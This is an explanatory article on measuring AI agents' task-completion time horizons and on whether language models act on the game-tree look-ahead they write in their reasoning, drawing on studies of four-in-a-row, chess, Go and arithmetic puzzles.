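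ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

A larger α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If an agent has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.7, its chance of success is 50 per cent on an eight-hour task, 67 per cent on a four-hour task and 80 per cent on a two-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. It also excludes work that people could easily divide up, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

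GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

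The speed of this growth is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

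Equal increases in the horizon also don't represent equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 METR tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

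Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't show how many steps an agent plans ahead. METR notes that agents need to look up less than people do, and often write code in one go that people would develop through repeated attempts. A task that takes a person two hours of exploration may therefore be mostly recognition for a model trained on a vast amount of code.

Agents also receive feedback as they work. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent can repeatedly run a program, read the error message and try a familiar repair, without predicting any of the errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, a model had to write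 the whole plan without feedback on whether any action had worked. The planning problems therefore provide better evidence of look-ahead, although the software tasks are closer to real work.

Models do worse at tasks that require judgement, where feedback is scarcer. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation involves anticipating how it will work in practice, so poor foresight could explain why the models' evaluations weren't useful. But reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where no program can check the answer, so the models have probably had less useful practice at such tasks.

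## Whether a language model acts on the futures it writes down

A language model can write "if I play here, the opponent has to block there" and then choose its move for some other reason. Success on formal planning problems doesn't rule this out, because the checker tests only the finished plan. Researchers can find out more by comparing what a model wrote with what it chose, and by deleting or altering parts of the text to see whether the choice changes.

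### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers picked this game because it is probably much rarer in training text than chess or Go, so models have less to remember, and because psychologists had already studied how people play it.

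Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete chains of thought. GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. A person did the same for 140 of them. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of cases and matched completely in 75 per cent. The rest typically differed by a single move.

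Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, although the weights were the same. The advantage was associated with breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Among models of equal breadth, those that looked further ahead did no better.

The models' maximum search depth averaged 1.78 plies, and even the deepest-searching model averaged only 3.48. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game, rising with expertise. That estimate comes from a different method, in which psychologists infer depth by fitting a search model to people's moves because, as *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* points out, human planning is unobservable. The players behind the estimate also had hours of practice, according to *People use fast and flat simulation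 to reason about new games*, and beginners search less deeply. The models may look ahead in their activations without writing it down.

### A rule that ignores the replies

To find out which parts of a tree influenced the move, Chen and colleagues tested four rules for predicting it. All four score a board by its features, such as pieces near the centre and unblocked lines of two or three, with weights fitted to each model's choices. They use the tree differently:

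- The no-tree rule scores the board after every legal move.
- The myopic rule scores the board after each first move the model considered, and ignores everything deeper.
- The full-tree rule applies minimax to the whole written tree.
- The discount rule mixes the last two.

When the opponent is to move, the discount rule gives a board s the value

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

where h(s) is the board's own score, s′ stands for the boards after the replies in the tree, and γ is between 0 and 1. In the invented two-move game, where A scores +3 and then −5 and B scores +1 and then 0, the myopic rule picks A and the full-tree rule picks B. The discount rule switches from A to B once γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

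The myopic rule explained the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, it was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may give the replies some weight.

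The myopic rule takes the opponent into account by counting the opponent's threats on the board. A player who notices three enemy pieces in an open line can block them without writing out the winning reply, and the models that gave such threats more weight won more games. The rule also compares several first moves, so the result suggests that these models do plan, but only one ply deep.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

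The fitted rules show only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of every move it mentioned. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, which on its own changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. They then deleted further paragraphs and had the model choose again without any new reasoning. The table shows how often the move changed.

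| Also deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

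The written reasoning clearly affects the move. But once the shallow paragraphs are restored, the deeper ones have almost no effect on the move, which fits the success of the myopic rule.

This experiment may underestimate the role of the deeper text. A paragraph that mentions only the candidate move can contain a verdict, such as "so this square wins", that the model reached by working through the replies. Restoring that paragraph could restore the move even if the verdict came from look-ahead. It also puts the name of the move back into the text, which alone might make the model choose it. A more direct test would alter a predicted reply before the model reaches its verdict and let it continue from there.

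Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for why deeper look-ahead has so little effect. A transformer may have trouble carrying values back through a tree spread over thousands of words. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of applying minimax. Or it may be sensible to ignore distant positions, because the model's predictions of them are unreliable. The models may still look further ahead because they are under little pressure to save computation, while people find thinking ahead effortful.

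The study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier, and the models with hidden reasoning may behave differently. Counting threats may also usually be enough in four-in-a-row. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that choosing each step by its immediate score can lead to arbitrarily bad results over a long task. Keeping more candidates doesn't remove the problem, but even a little look-ahead makes a system capable of more. A shallow method that works on a 36-square board could therefore fail badly on a long project.

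### Evidence from other games

No 2026 study repeats the whole experiment in another game, but several test parts of it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) deleted individual sentences from a model's reasoning in 250 repeated games against five kinds of opponent, and also found that the reasoning can influence the model's behaviour. When the opponent's strategy was hard to identify, the model spent nearly half of its reasoning reviewing earlier rounds. It left other calculations until late and sometimes abandoned a correct belief just before choosing.

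A model can also choose the right move when its written look-ahead is wrong. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model that learned a game on a three-by-three board by reinforcement learning. In one example, the model wrote that its move would force the opponent to block on a certain square, but that square was already occupied. The move was still optimal by minimax. In another, the model miscounted the pieces and the empty squares and again chose an optimal move. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt instead of searching.

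Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *TsuGO*. They gave models Go problems in which one move saves or kills a group of stones, and extracted search trees from the models' reasoning. On the hardest problems, without a list of options, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the key move 19 per cent of the time. KataGo found it 43 per cent of the time with 200 simulations, and a tree search without a neural network found it 1 per cent of the time.

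Stronger models considered the correct move earlier and spent more of their reasoning on it, which mattered more than the width or depth of the tree. But a model that already favours a move will probably write more about it, so the correlation doesn't show that the written search produced the answer.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the move

Whether a model uses the comparison of options it writes down depends partly on its training. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves, writes a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each, and then names the best one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward some copies only for good moves, and others also for written claims that agreed with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis.

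Rewarding only the move raised the share of best moves found by Qwen3-8B from 21 to 53 per cent. But in 28 per cent of positions, the model now named a different move from the one it had rated most likely to win. A model based on Llama did this in 69 per cent of positions. When the rewards also covered the reasoning, such contradictions fell to about 2 per cent, and both models found slightly more of the best moves.

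Kim and colleagues then altered the written chances of winning so that the candidate moves ranked differently. The final move changed in 93.6 per cent of positions when training had rewarded reasoning, but in only 41.5 per cent when it had rewarded moves alone. With training that rewarded reasoning, then, the written comparison largely determines the move. This experiment is close to the test of planning proposed for the invented two-move game.

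It is less clear that the written continuations determine the chances of winning. Even with the extra rewards, only 38 per cent of the moves in Qwen3-8B's continuations matched Stockfish's, and the model's rating was only 36 Elo points higher than that of the copy rewarded for moves alone. It had started to use its written comparison without playing much better, so that copy must have had another way of finding good moves.

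Unwritten reasoning can be just as loosely connected to a model's choice. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that reasons in its activations before it answers. Swapping or randomising the content of this hidden reasoning barely affected the model's play, but setting it to exactly zero ruined its play. The result comes from one training run per version, and the model matched Stockfish's preferred move only 9 to 10 per cent of the time.

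### Search run by a program around the model

An outside program can force the comparison to decide the outcome. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tried this with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

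At each step, the program has GPT-4 propose several calculations and judge whether the remaining numbers are sure, likely or unable to reach 24. The program keeps the five most promising results and continues from those. GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of 100 fairly hard games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 per cent with this search. It still solved 45 per cent when the program kept only one result at each step. About 60 per cent of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first calculation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24.

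*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes this division of labour in terms of older search programs. The outside program decides which branches to explore, while the language model only suggests steps and estimates how promising they are, much as AlphaZero's network does.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to board games, using a transformer with 2.7 billion weights trained entirely on game text. Given a position, the model writes out the legal moves with a value for each, and can also write the position that follows a move. It updated the board correctly in 99.6 per cent of random chess positions unlike any in normal play. In chess, Monte Carlo tree search can therefore use the model in place of the rules, much as MuZero uses its learned model. In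 Hex, a board game in which players try to connect two sides of the board, the search still needed a game engine.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | not tested | not tested |

These are Elo ratings, and each game has its own scale. More search helped in all three games, though each extra simulation added less. In Connect Four and Hex, the player without search also used a cruder way of scoring moves, which probably accounts for part of the first jump in rating. Schultz and colleagues warn that the chess ratings are imprecise because they are based on ratings from fast games, for which the search is too slow.

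### Search written by the model itself

A model can also learn to write out a search itself, without an outside program. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that language models rarely see useful mistakes in training, because most text gives the result of a decision and leaves out the false starts. They used simple search programs to generate 500,000 written searches for Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. The searches included dead ends and returns to earlier steps, and only 57 per cent reached the target.

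One such search for a way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 starts by listing several subtractions and exploring the numbers each one leaves. After many failures, it returns to an early result, 74 − 44 = 30, and reaches 18 with 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

A small transformer trained on these searches solved 51 per cent of new problems. One trained only on direct solutions to the same problems solved 26 per cent, even though all its examples were correct. Further training that rewarded correct answers added 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4 per cent of a set of hard problems that none of the original search programs had solved.

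In Countdown, the written search had to produce the answer, because Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the text contained a correct series of calculations. A four-in-a-row player, by contrast, can write a long analysis and then name any legal move, whether or not it follows from the analysis.

Schultz and colleagues extended this kind of training to chess. They turned minimax trees, with values from Stockfish, into text and trained their model to write such a tree before naming its move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how far to look ahead. The model produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6 per cent of 5,980 sampled positions. It played better with larger trees, up to four moves per position and two steps beyond the initial evaluation.

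In one position, the model's initial evaluation favoured a move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. This switch and the gains from larger trees are good evidence that this model, unlike those Chen and colleagues tested, uses what it writes. Its training examples showed how to carry values back from later positions to the first move, which ordinary text rarely does. But making those examples required an engine that could already evaluate chess positions, and most tasks people give language models have no such engine.
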